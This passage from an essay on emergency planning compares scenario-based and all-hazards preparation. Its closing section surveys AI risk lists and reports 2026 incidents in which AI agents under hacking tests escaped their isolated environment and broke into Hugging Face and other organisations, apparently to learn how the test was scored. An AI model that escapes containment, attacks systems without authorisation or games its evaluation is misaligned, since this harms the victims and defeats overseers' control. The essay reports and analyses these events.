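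The list of scenarios is weak evidence for critics' claim after the hurricane that the government had prepared for the wrong disasters. A major hurricane was on the list, and most of the resulting capabilities would have helped New Orleans. The grants are better evidence, because Congress and the president had asked for special emphasis on terrorism and the money was distributed accordingly, regardless of what the capability list contained. In its testimony after the storm, available in the Congressional Digest's *Oversight of National Efforts* (2005), GAO called for a better balance between terrorism and natural disasters.

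Katrina did not test the finished method either, because the department had published only an interim goal and planned to have its systems for measuring and filling gaps running by October 2008. In 2006 GAO called for realistic exercises to test capabilities, and for officials to fix the problems these exposed. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009) still called for FEMA to complete and connect its planning, exercises and assessments. In March 2011 a GAO director testified that FEMA had made limited progress in assessing the country's capabilities, according to LegiStorm's *Disaster planning*. Officials had produced a list of capabilities in little more than a year, but after seven years they still could not show how much of each the country had.

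President Barack Obama replaced the Bush directive that same month. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System* describes the new policy as an evolution of the old one, with less emphasis on the planning scenarios. The *National Preparedness Goal* (2011) lists 31 "core capabilities", and a later edition has 32, according to the Simons Center's *FEMA releases updated National Preparedness Goal*. The new capabilities included reducing long-term vulnerability, which the old list had neglected in favour of preventing and responding to attacks.

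Officials still needed named events to plan for capabilities. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011) first grouped known threats into a set of national-level events. To work out what response and recovery would require, officials then imagined a disaster that struck without warning and set off others, and based its demands on a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody expected that combination, but officials used it to estimate how much the country might need at once. A planner could use a wild card in the same way.

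Some of the first targets were too vague to reveal a gap. One was to "maximize" the screening of cargo and passengers linked to an imminent attack, and no agency could be sure it had done this. FEMA later gave states and cities standard sentences to fill in with their own numbers, such as how many people they must be able to evacuate and in how many hours. Each community picks the threats it finds most demanding, sets its targets and reports every year how far it falls short. This is much closer to the fifth step, but communities assess themselves, and one that wants a grant has a reason to report a large gap.

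In Domestic Preparedness, the Maryland emergency official Chas Eby prefers the term "hazard agnostic" to "all-hazards" because emergency managers now also handle elections and humanitarian crises. In March 2025, a presidential order asked officials to move infrastructure policy away from an all-hazards approach.

### Readiness in Israeli hospitals

If shared functions matter as much as the method assumes, an organisation that is ready for one emergency should be fairly ready for others. Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) tested this in Israel's 24 acute-care hospitals in *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*. Inspectors scored each hospital's readiness for a mass-casualty event such as a bombing, a mass chemical poisoning, and a biological event such as a pandemic. Their checklist had 490 items, of which 239 applied to all three kinds of emergency.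 One item for chemical emergencies, for example, was having at least 15 protective masks within immediate reach in the emergency department.

Hospitals that scored well for one kind of emergency tended to score well for the others, but the correlations were moderate. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking, the correlation was 0.55 between mass casualties and chemicals, 0.54 between mass casualties and biological events, and 0.46 between chemicals and biological events. A hospital's rank on one kind of emergency accounts for about 20% to 30% of the variation in its rank on another, so much of its readiness was specific to the kind of emergency.

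Training and drills carried over best. Hospitals with good drills for any one of the three emergencies tended to be better prepared for all of them. Equipment carried over less. Good equipment for chemical emergencies correlated with readiness for those (0.75) but not with readiness for either of the others. This makes sense because a nurse who has practised receiving a hundred patients at once can use that experience after a bombing or a chemical leak, while a decontamination shower is little help with influenza. It also fits the arithmetic above, where drills are among the shared functions and much of the equipment is among the separate ones.

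The study supports the all-hazards approach less strongly than its title suggests. Adini and colleagues acknowledge that good leadership might explain the correlations, because a committed director will probably prepare a hospital for everything. Some of the correlations also result partly from how the scores were constructed. Drills are one component of a hospital's total score, so the 0.93 correlation between biological drills and biological readiness is unsurprising. It is unclear from the paper whether items common to all three emergencies counted towards each score. If they did, the three scores would be correlated even if preparing for one emergency did not improve readiness for the others.

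More importantly, every hospital followed the same national policy. Israel's health ministry tells them all to use similar principles in every emergency, with the same reception sites and, as far as possible, the same staff in the same places. The study therefore had no hospitals with separate plans for comparison. The inspectors also measured preparation, not how hospitals performed in a disaster. The study therefore cannot establish that policymakers should discourage separate plans for each type of emergency, as Adini and colleagues conclude, though that may be good advice.

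### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a rare example of an industry that switched from preparing for named events to preparing by function, and it did so because of an accident. Before 1979, American reactor operators had separate emergency procedures for particular accidents, such as a broken steam pipe or a loss of cooling water. They had to work out which accident they were facing before they could choose a procedure.

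On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened and failed to close, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to shut it. The plant's procedure for a loss of cooling water described both pressure and water level falling, but because this leak was at the top of the system, the pressure fell while the water gauge reading rose. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The operators had not recognised the event their procedure covered, a weakness that Casner and colleagues later found in airline pilots.

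The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required the industry to rewrite its emergency procedures around symptoms and safety functions. The version for Westinghouse-designed reactors ranks six functions by priority. Operators check that the nuclear reaction has stopped, the core is being cooled, the heat has somewhere to go, the reactor vessel is safe from cracking, the containment building is intact, and the cooling system holds the right amount of water. Each function has a status colour from green to red. If one turns red, operators leave what they are doing and follow a procedure to restore it, whether or not they know what went wrong.

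The industry kept its procedures for named accidents. In the Westinghouse system, the crew still tries to identify the accident and follows the procedure for it, because a procedure written for a burst pipe is quicker and more precise if a pipe really has burst. Meanwhile, one staff member keeps checking the six functions in case the diagnosis is wrong.

No American reactor core has melted since 1979, but it is hard to attribute this to the new procedures alone, because the industry also improved its training, built more simulators, redesigned control rooms and set up a body to share lessons between plants. Symptom-based procedures also depend on people following them. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all the water supply to its steam generators. The procedure called for an emergency method of cooling, but the shift supervisor held back because it would have contaminated the containment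 building and he expected the pumps to restart soon. The pumps did restart and the core was unharmed, but he had relied on his own diagnosis instead of the procedure.

The procedures also depend on instruments. When the 2011 tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, some control rooms lost even battery power, so operators could not read the water level in the reactors. Staff took batteries from cars to get a few gauges working. In response, American regulators required plants to keep portable pumps and generators for a loss of power from any cause, and the industry stores more sets in Memphis and Phoenix. Here too, engineers learned from a particular disaster which function they had taken for granted.

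### Preparedness indices and COVID-19

If general capabilities help, countries with more of them should have come through COVID-19 better. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019, seemed to offer a way to check. It scored 195 countries on 140 questions about areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, but both then suffered far more deaths per person than South Korea, which ranked ninth.

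A study in *The Lancet* in February 2022 compared COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries up to September 2021. It estimated infections instead of relying on reported cases, and adjusted for differences such as age and the season in which outbreaks occurred. Preparedness indices had no meaningful association with how many people were infected or what share of the infected died. Countries where people trusted their government had fewer infections, and the association was stronger for trust in one another. Much of the variation between countries remained unexplained, including about 44% of the variation in the share of infected people who died.

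Ledesma and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They pointed out that countries with good surveillance find more of their deaths, which makes prepared countries look worse than unprepared ones. They therefore used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusted them for age and national income. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths.

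The finding held with excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation but disappeared with those from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Ledesma and colleagues think those estimates understate deaths in countries with poor records. That is plausible, but it makes the test depend on estimates for the countries where deaths were poorly counted. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, though they were open about the results that went against them.

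The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the parts of the index that Ledesma and colleagues linked to fewer deaths was a category on a country's general circumstances, such as political stability and public confidence in government. The *Lancet* study found much the same with its measures of trust. Neither result provides much evidence about laboratories or stockpiles on their own.

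The index is also a poor measure of capability as Davis and FEMA use the word. It relied on public documents, so a country could earn points for a law or plan without showing that it worked. A country may also fail to use the capabilities it has. The United States had some of the best laboratories in the world in February 2020, but its first official test kits were faulty, and for weeks few other laboratories were allowed to use their own. A score based on how quickly a country could test 10,000 people for a new virus in an unannounced drill would have been a fairer test of capability-based planning.

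### Whether it works better than planning by scenario

None of this evidence compares the two approaches directly. The Israeli hospitals all used the all-hazards approach, the nuclear industry combined functions with named accidents, and the index scored countries that had plans of both kinds. The evidence suggests that preparation partly carries over from one emergency to another, especially where it consists of trained people. This makes six wholly separate plans look wasteful, but it cannot show that a team that considered only functions would do better than one that considered scenarios.

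It is doubtful that any team could list the functions needed in an emergency without imagining particular events. Its members would probably list the functions that recent events required. Engineers learned from Three Mile Island that operators need help when they cannot identify the accident, and from Fukushima that operators need power for their gauges. Planners can learn such things with less harm from imaginary events, which is a better argument for wild cards than Petersen's claim that knowing about an event makes its solution obvious.

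A fair experiment would give two groups of local agencies the same budget. One group would write separate plans for three hazards. The other would identify the functions those hazards share, build them, and add short supplements. Evaluators would then test both groups, without notice, on one of the three hazards and on a fourth that neither had considered. The separate plans might perform better on the familiar hazard and the shared functions on the new one. The size of each advantage would help planners decide how to divide their money between the two approaches.

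If scenarios are mainly a source of tasks, planners can also judge each one by the tasks it adds. A fifth chemical attack on the American list would have added almost nothing, however frightening it was. The scenario about foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people, added tasks that hurricanes don't create, such as tracing and destroying infected herds. An unlikely event may deserve a place on the list if it requires something that no likelier event does. Planners who choose scenarios this way can stop when new ones no longer change the list of functions.

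## Hazards that need their own plan

In the Israeli hospitals, good chemical equipment was associated with readiness for chemical emergencies but not for other kinds. An organisation that prepares only for the needs that emergencies share will therefore be weakest when the response depends on something that only one hazard requires. Critics of all-hazards planning start from this weakness, and some want planners to go back to preparing for particular dangers.

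### The top-hazards argument

Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg (2020), in *Top hazards approach*, argue that all-hazards planning artificially combines very different emergencies and often leaves the public poorly prepared. They propose that planners rank hazards by local indicators of risk and prepare separately for the highest-ranked ones, which they think would still be cost-effective.

Concern for the public is reasonable, because an official can look up the appendix on chlorine but a family has only what it remembers. The right action also varies with the hazard. People on a coast should run uphill after a strong earthquake, while people near a chemical leak should usually go indoors and shut the windows. General advice to keep water and a torch at home is sound for both, but it won't save anyone in the first ten minutes.

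In the earlier example of a county with six hazards, the full programme required 46 units, including the work of adapting the shared functions to each hazard. If the county did the specific work for only its top two hazards, the total would fall to 7 + 3 × 2 + 7 × 2 × ½ = 20 units, but the other four hazards would have only the unadapted shared functions.

Wild cards will nearly always be among those four. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* recommends that hospitals in the region give priority to extreme temperatures, floods and storms, based on the disasters of the past two decades. A ranking made the same way in 2019 would probably have left out a pandemic. The top-hazards approach therefore supports naming events, but mostly likely ones.

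Both sides cite COVID-19. Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, treat it as further evidence that shared plans are not enough. Yet Britain had put pandemic influenza at the top of its list and given it a separate plan, much as the top-hazards approach recommends, and that plan suited COVID-19 badly. When other disasters struck India, Japan and the Philippines during the pandemic, evacuation centres did not have enough masks, partitions and isolation rooms, which *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* attributes to planning for one hazard at a time.

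A related complaint is that the phrase "all hazards" can hide a lack of depth, since an agency with one generalist can claim to cover everything. ProPublica's *What Emergency Managers Say They Need More Than Ever* cites a July 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory in which more than half of 1,689 local American agencies had at most one permanent full-time employee. Samantha Montano, who teaches emergency management at the Massachusetts Maritime Academy, told ProPublica that reducing cyber risks and recovering from a tornado require "different skill sets", and that it was ludicrous to expect one part-time worker or volunteer to have them all. She is right, but the same worker could not write six good specialised plans either. Small agencies need more staff, or specialists shared by several counties, whichever planning method they use.

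### The American move to "risk-informed" planning

The US government has gone further than these critics, at least in written policy. On 18 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. It directed officials to review infrastructure policy and "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach", which means deciding what to protect by estimating the size of each risk. It also directed them to move general preparedness policy, including the Obama directive behind the list of core capabilities, away from all-hazards planning.

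Trump also ordered a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and hostile risks to infrastructure. Unlike the British register, it is explicitly meant to guide federal budget priorities, as well as state and private investment. That could tie risk estimates to funding, which the British procedure does not do, but errors in the estimates would then misdirect more money.

Officials missed the deadlines. The order called for a strategy within 90 days, but the White House issued the strategy on 23 June 2026, a year late. The register was due in November 2025, but on 26 October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, was still promising to help the White House develop the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

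The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". Its main evidence is the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers. Stronger storms or more building in places that flood could also raise costs, so the trend is weak evidence against the all-hazards approach. The strategy does not rank any hazards. It calls for realistic assessments of risk in place of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", which would rule out many wild cards. Officials who consider only risks they can quantify with confidence will favour hazards with long records.

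Even familiar hazards are hard to score. In September 2026, GAO's *Disaster Risk* called for improvements to the National Risk Index, a FEMA tool that communities use to look up their risk from natural disasters.

CISA's own strategy, published the same day in October, gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrates on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm to public safety, the economy and national security. That is sensible, but it is less of a break from all-hazards planning than it sounds, because a water plant that serves three million people is important whether a hacker or a flood shuts it down.

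In *Resilience EO* (2025), a discussion among members of the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM), emergency managers were divided about the order. Stephen Stassen, an administrator in Illinois, called the change much more than a policy tweak, while others found the order vague. One member welcomed a complete re-evaluation because he thought federal rules were stifling local work. Another pointed out that all-hazards planners have never prepared equally for everything, so the two approaches are hard to separate. Michael Prasad, who runs a research centre on emergency management, asked whether communities' yearly reports to FEMA on threats and gaps didn't already do this. He hoped officials would not base the register on past events alone.

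One member quoted the federal law that governs FEMA, which requires a "risk-based, all-hazards strategy" that builds common capabilities and also the unique ones needed for the types of incident that pose the greatest risk. Congress had therefore already required both, and a president cannot repeal a law by executive order.

These are the views of a few members who chose to post. The association itself continued to support the older approach. During a federal budget dispute in March 2026, IAEM (2026) stated that its members "adhere to the principle of 'all-hazards' readiness". It seems to have been more worried about funding than about method. In April, IAEM (2026) said it was deeply alarmed by a proposal to cut FEMA's preparedness grants by $1.3 billion, which would reduce both shared and specialised capabilities.

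### When a specific plan is worth having

All-hazards planners already add short supplements for particular hazards. Four features of an event increase the value of writing a separate plan instead.

A named plan is useful when preparing takes longer than the warning allows. Forecasters can see a severe solar storm coming one to three days ahead. Such a storm could damage the large transformers that carry electricity across a country, and in recent years buyers have waited up to about four years for a new one. A power company that wants spares has to order them long before any warning. A river flood is different because it often gives days of notice, and sandbags take only hours to fill. The plan for a solar storm also has to be specific, because manufacturers build many large transformers for a particular site, and a spare for one substation may not fit another.

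Some hazards need their own plan because treating them takes specialised stock or skill. Malignant hyperthermia is a reaction to certain anaesthetics that makes the muscles burn energy uncontrollably and the body overheat. It happens in at most about one anaesthetic in 10,000, so many anaesthetists never see a case. One drug, dantrolene, treats it, and hospitals must have it within reach. Roughly 80% of patients died in the 1960s, compared with fewer than 10% today. Better monitoring and the diagnosis of milder cases explain part of the fall, but a good general operating team without the drug would still lose many patients.

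Specialised skill includes knowing how to protect rescuers. When members of a cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, St Luke's hospital received 640 patients in a day. Staff treated many of them before removing their contaminated clothes, and nearly a quarter of the staff who answered a later questionnaire reported symptoms of poisoning. Adini and colleagues describe how the Israeli hospitals plan for this risk by covering decontamination and isolation rooms separately within otherwise shared plans. *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* concludes that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents need specific preparation in addition to general preparation.

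Sometimes the usual response to a disaster is the wrong one. FEMA advises people downwind of a nuclear explosion to get inside a solid building within minutes and stay there for a day unless officials tell them otherwise. They would want to drive away, but a car gives little protection from radioactive fallout. The advice is to wait because fallout decays quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, so a rate of 1,000 units after one hour drops to about 100 after seven hours and 10 after 49. Even a city with a good general evacuation plan could do harm by using it on the first day.

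**An adversary who adapts.** Unlike earthquakes, attackers respond to defenses by looking for whatever the defenders have neglected. Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors after the September 2001 attacks. That December a man tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, in 2006 British police stopped a plot to use liquid explosives, and in 2009 a man hid a bomb in his underwear. A plan against one method goes out of date quickly, sometimes because it worked and attackers switched to another. Knowledge of a particular opponent lasts longer, though defenders have to keep revising it. CISA's strategy follows this reasoning by aiming to find and remove intruders already inside infrastructure networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026).

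Adaptation also helps to explain why American defence planners have returned to naming enemies. The Pentagon adopted capability-based planning in 2001, when it had no rival of comparable strength. Its 2018 strategy made competition with China and Russia the main priority, and its 2022 strategy called China the "pacing challenge", the opponent against which the armed forces should measure themselves. Naming an enemy made some choices easier. From 2020 the Marine Corps gave up all its tanks to spend more on missiles and small units for fighting around islands in the western Pacific. Cutting a whole type of weapon would have been hard to justify if the aim had been to be fairly good at everything.

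Several retired Marine generals objected that the Corps would be less useful everywhere else, which is a risk of any specific plan. But Davis also wanted planners to think about real opponents, so the newer strategies conflict less with his view than with the idea of planning with no enemy in mind.

### Surgical crisis checklists

Operating-room crises such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding offer a rare chance to measure how much a specific plan helps. They are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician, so they resemble a wild card on a small scale. Surgical teams usually work from memory in these crises, whereas pilots use a written checklist in an emergency.

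Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested whether written steps help surgical teams in a crisis. According to Becker's ASC's *Surgical checklists improve safety in OR crises*, 17 teams from one teaching hospital and two community hospitals took part in 106 simulated crises. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. Every team did better with checklists, so the average improvement was not due to a few weak teams. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

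A patient may need every vital step in a crisis. Suppose there are ten, and a team has a 77% chance of completing each one from memory and a 94% chance with a checklist, independently of the others. The team would complete all ten about 7% of the time from memory (0.77¹⁰) and about 54% of the time with a checklist (0.94¹⁰). Real mistakes probably cluster, so the true gap would differ.

Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward in which staff missed 10% of critical steps with a written aid and 33% without one. In another, in intensive care, staff completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without.

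*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, however, reports a randomised trial in which checklists had no significant effect on the care that primary care staff gave in simulated emergencies at their own workplaces. Staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly in 76% of cases, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. A checklist can remind staff to give adrenaline, but it can't teach them the physical skill. The surgical teams already had the skills and mainly needed help remembering the order of work under stress. The earlier trials also used volunteers in simulated rooms, who may have been keener on checklists than most of their colleagues.

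A written plan for a named event seems to work best when trained people already know an effective response but seldom get to use it. They must also recognise which event they are in, as the fault at Three Mile Island showed. The surgical checklists partly deal with this, because the published set covers symptoms, such as low blood pressure and low oxygen, as well as named crises. Most wild cards don't meet the first condition, since nobody knows an effective response to, for example, a disease that does not exist yet.

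### Disease X and prototype pathogens

In February 2018 the WHO revised its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The list included threats such as Ebola, Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah virus, and ended with "Disease X", a serious international epidemic caused by a microbe not yet known to make people ill. Because its symptoms, death rate and route of infection were unknown, officials could not write a response plan for it. The WHO included it to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases, including an unknown one.

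The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities founded a year earlier, used the idea to fund vaccine platforms. A platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new microbe by changing one component, such as a genetic sequence. In 2018 and 2019 CEPI promised up to about $53 million to three such projects, at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac.

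All three turned to COVID-19 in 2020, but none produced a vaccine that went into general use. Queensland's vaccine contained a fragment of an HIV protein that made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV, so the developers abandoned it. CureVac's first vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial. Imperial decided not to run large trials of its vaccine after others had succeeded.

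The fastest successful vaccines owed more to research on named viruses. Barney Graham, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health, had been promoting what he called the prototype pathogen approach. Researchers choose one representative virus from each of the roughly two dozen families known to infect people, work out which part of it the immune system should attack, and develop a trial vaccine. If a dangerous relative appears, they can adapt that design.

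MERS was the representative for coronaviruses. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter a cell, and the protein changes shape in the process. Antibodies work best against the original shape, but the protein is unstable and tends to change into the later one. In 2017 Graham and his collaborators reported that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one, held the MERS spike in its original shape. When Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, the team made the same two changes. Graham's institute and the company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days, and the first volunteer received it 63 days later, on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech used the same two changes. US regulators authorised both vaccines that December.

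The proline changes helped but were not essential, since the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca worked without them. That team had started from a MERS vaccine it had already tested in people. The messenger RNA technology that Moderna and BioNTech used came from decades of work on other diseases, including cancer. Governments then spent billions of dollars on large trials and on factories that began production before the results were in. The WHO had added Disease X less than two years before the pandemic, too recently for the listing to deserve much of the credit.

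British planners and the vaccine researchers had both learned from SARS and MERS. British officials assumed the next outbreak would be as small as SARS. The vaccine researchers used MERS to learn how coronaviruses in general infect cells, and most of what they learned was still true of the new virus. They were also lucky that the pandemic virus came from a family they had studied. For a virus from a neglected family, they would have had the vaccine platforms but no design to use with them. The method can fail even for a well-studied virus, as it has with HIV for four decades.

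The WHO has since moved closer to Graham's approach. Its 2024 review covered 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, and recommended studying prototypes from across these groups, including families that have not yet caused a large epidemic. CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with about eleven months for COVID-19.

By contrast, the American government has cut its support for messenger RNA, one of the main platforms. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, saying that these vaccines did not protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. It moved the money to other kinds of vaccine, including an older type made from whole inactivated viruses. Developers can also make that type against a new virus, but they usually have to grow the virus in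 quantity first, a step that messenger RNA vaccines don't need.

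## Lists of AI catastrophes and what they have led to

People who plan for AI disasters are in much the same position as the WHO was with Disease X. The worst events they fear have never happened, and the systems that might cause them may not exist yet. Researchers, governments and companies have written many lists of these dangers. In the summer of 2026, AI systems that several companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers. This was an early test of the lists, because many of them had named something close to it.

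### Catalogues, assessments and short lists

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest list, a database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The database held about 700 at its launch in 2024, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that one revision in December 2025 added about 200. The entries include biased decisions, fraud, job losses and energy use as well as weapons that could kill huge numbers of people, and most are not wild cards. Many overlap because the same danger appears in different frameworks. The compilers sort the entries into 24 types, with an average of about 72 each.

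The compilers wanted a common vocabulary for researchers, auditors, companies and policymakers, who often use the same word for different problems. They also found that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks in the others. This is the missing-branch problem from the fault-tree experiments, and a catalogue is a sensible remedy. List fatigue is less of a worry here because nobody has to act on all 1,725 entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that organisations have used the catalogue to design sets of controls and classify real incidents, but nobody has shown that this made an AI system safer.

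Expert assessments contain much shorter lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and the weakening of people's ability to make their own choices. It summarises the evidence for governments and, by design, recommends no policies.

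The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a list of five priority threats in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, these are cyberattacks, democratic instability, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. The institute's recommendations include binding rules and research on containing AI systems. It notes that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor, because engineers have yet to establish whether they could safely shut down a system already in wide use.

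The shortest lists commit developers to specific actions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. If a model reached the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI had to put safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also needed safeguards during development. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers of the most powerful models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must assess and reduce each risk and report serious incidents.

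| List | Entries | Purpose | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | 1,725 | Common reference | Researchers, auditors, policymakers |
| Bengio and colleagues | 8 | Summary of evidence | Governments |
| Alan Turing Institute | 5 | Priorities for research and regulation | Governments, researchers |
| EU code of practice | 4 | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Developers, EU regulators |
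| OpenAI's 2025 framework | 3 | Deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards | OpenAI |

### Ranking the 24 types of risk

The MIT researchers have tried to shorten their catalogue by asking experts which risks matter most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts judged each of the 24 types of risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. Because three-quarters of the types pass that threshold, it does little to set priorities.

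The figures may also be too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower total, but the forecasters Tetlock studied also gave inflated totals when they considered many imagined outcomes. On the other hand, the survey defines catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold.

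The experts gave more useful answers when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five types of risk then stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. A government with little money could reasonably start with cheap precautions against the other thirteen and look for new ideas about these five.

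### When a short list changed a safeguard

There is good evidence that a short list can change what a company does before anything goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that May, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold in its policy. As with Gollwitzer's if-then plans, staff did not have to start debating safeguards from scratch when the model was ready for release.

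AI companies write most of these lists themselves and can rewrite them. The Business Times opinion column *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Some changes may have been justified, since a company learns more about a danger as it tests more models. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company moved a threshold because of what it learned or because of competition. Bengio and colleagues note that most of these commitments are still voluntary.

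### AI in the UK register

British officials have treated AI as a "chronic risk" since the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), replying in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would. He pointed out that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that officials had included it in their separate analysis of such risks. He added that the science department's own AI risk register contained loss-of-control scenarios.

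The next edition came out in July. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, lists five of the seven new risks, and none of the five is about losing control of AI. It mentions AI as a reason cyber attacks are becoming more common and more sophisticated, which is a danger from people who use AI.

The chronic label suits some forms of loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes passive from active forms. In the passive form, people gradually stop overseeing AI systems because the decisions are too fast or too hard to follow, or because competitors who automate more are getting ahead. That could take years, like the other dangers on the chronic list. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, which could happen in days. Officials could keep the passive form on the chronic list and still write a reasonable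 worst-case scenario for the active form, as they do for attacks and accidents.

Which list a danger appears on affects who has to think about it. Entries on the main register reach local planners, but a hospital manager or a council's emergency officer will probably never see a scenario in the science department's register, even if it is just as carefully written.

### The breaches of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, just before the new register appeared, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment, and hundreds of them got out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the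 test was scored.

There were other such incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and that one agent had hacked an Australian government website in June. Anthropic disclosed two such events, and Meta and Google one each. The same outside firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents in several cases, so the events are not independent, and a weakness in its testing arrangements could account for some of them.

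Many people had named the general danger of losing control of AI. The UK government (2023) listed it in a discussion paper for the first international summit on AI safety. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, gave it a chapter in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, complained in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers often treated the subject as science fiction. It graded loss of control by severity. At the fifth and highest level, corrective measures fail and harm spreads widely. In a *Q&A* (2026), the think tank predicted that loss of control would come on gradually.

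Whether the July attack was a loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged early in 2026 that existing systems were not capable of this. OpenAI regained control, so the attack does not contradict that judgment, but it shows the drawback of listing only the extreme case. Engineers who find an agent where it should not be need to know what to do long before the situation is irreversible, and a graded scale gives them a cue at each step.

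Few people had predicted an attack of quite this kind. Weeks earlier, Cambridge researchers worried about criminals and hostile states had identified cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate danger from AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. But nobody ordered the July cyberattack, which came from a test that a leading developer was running. Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were increasingly able to find loopholes in evaluations, but they feared that testers would miss a dangerous ability. In July the testers were looking for hacking ability, and the agents used it on someone else.

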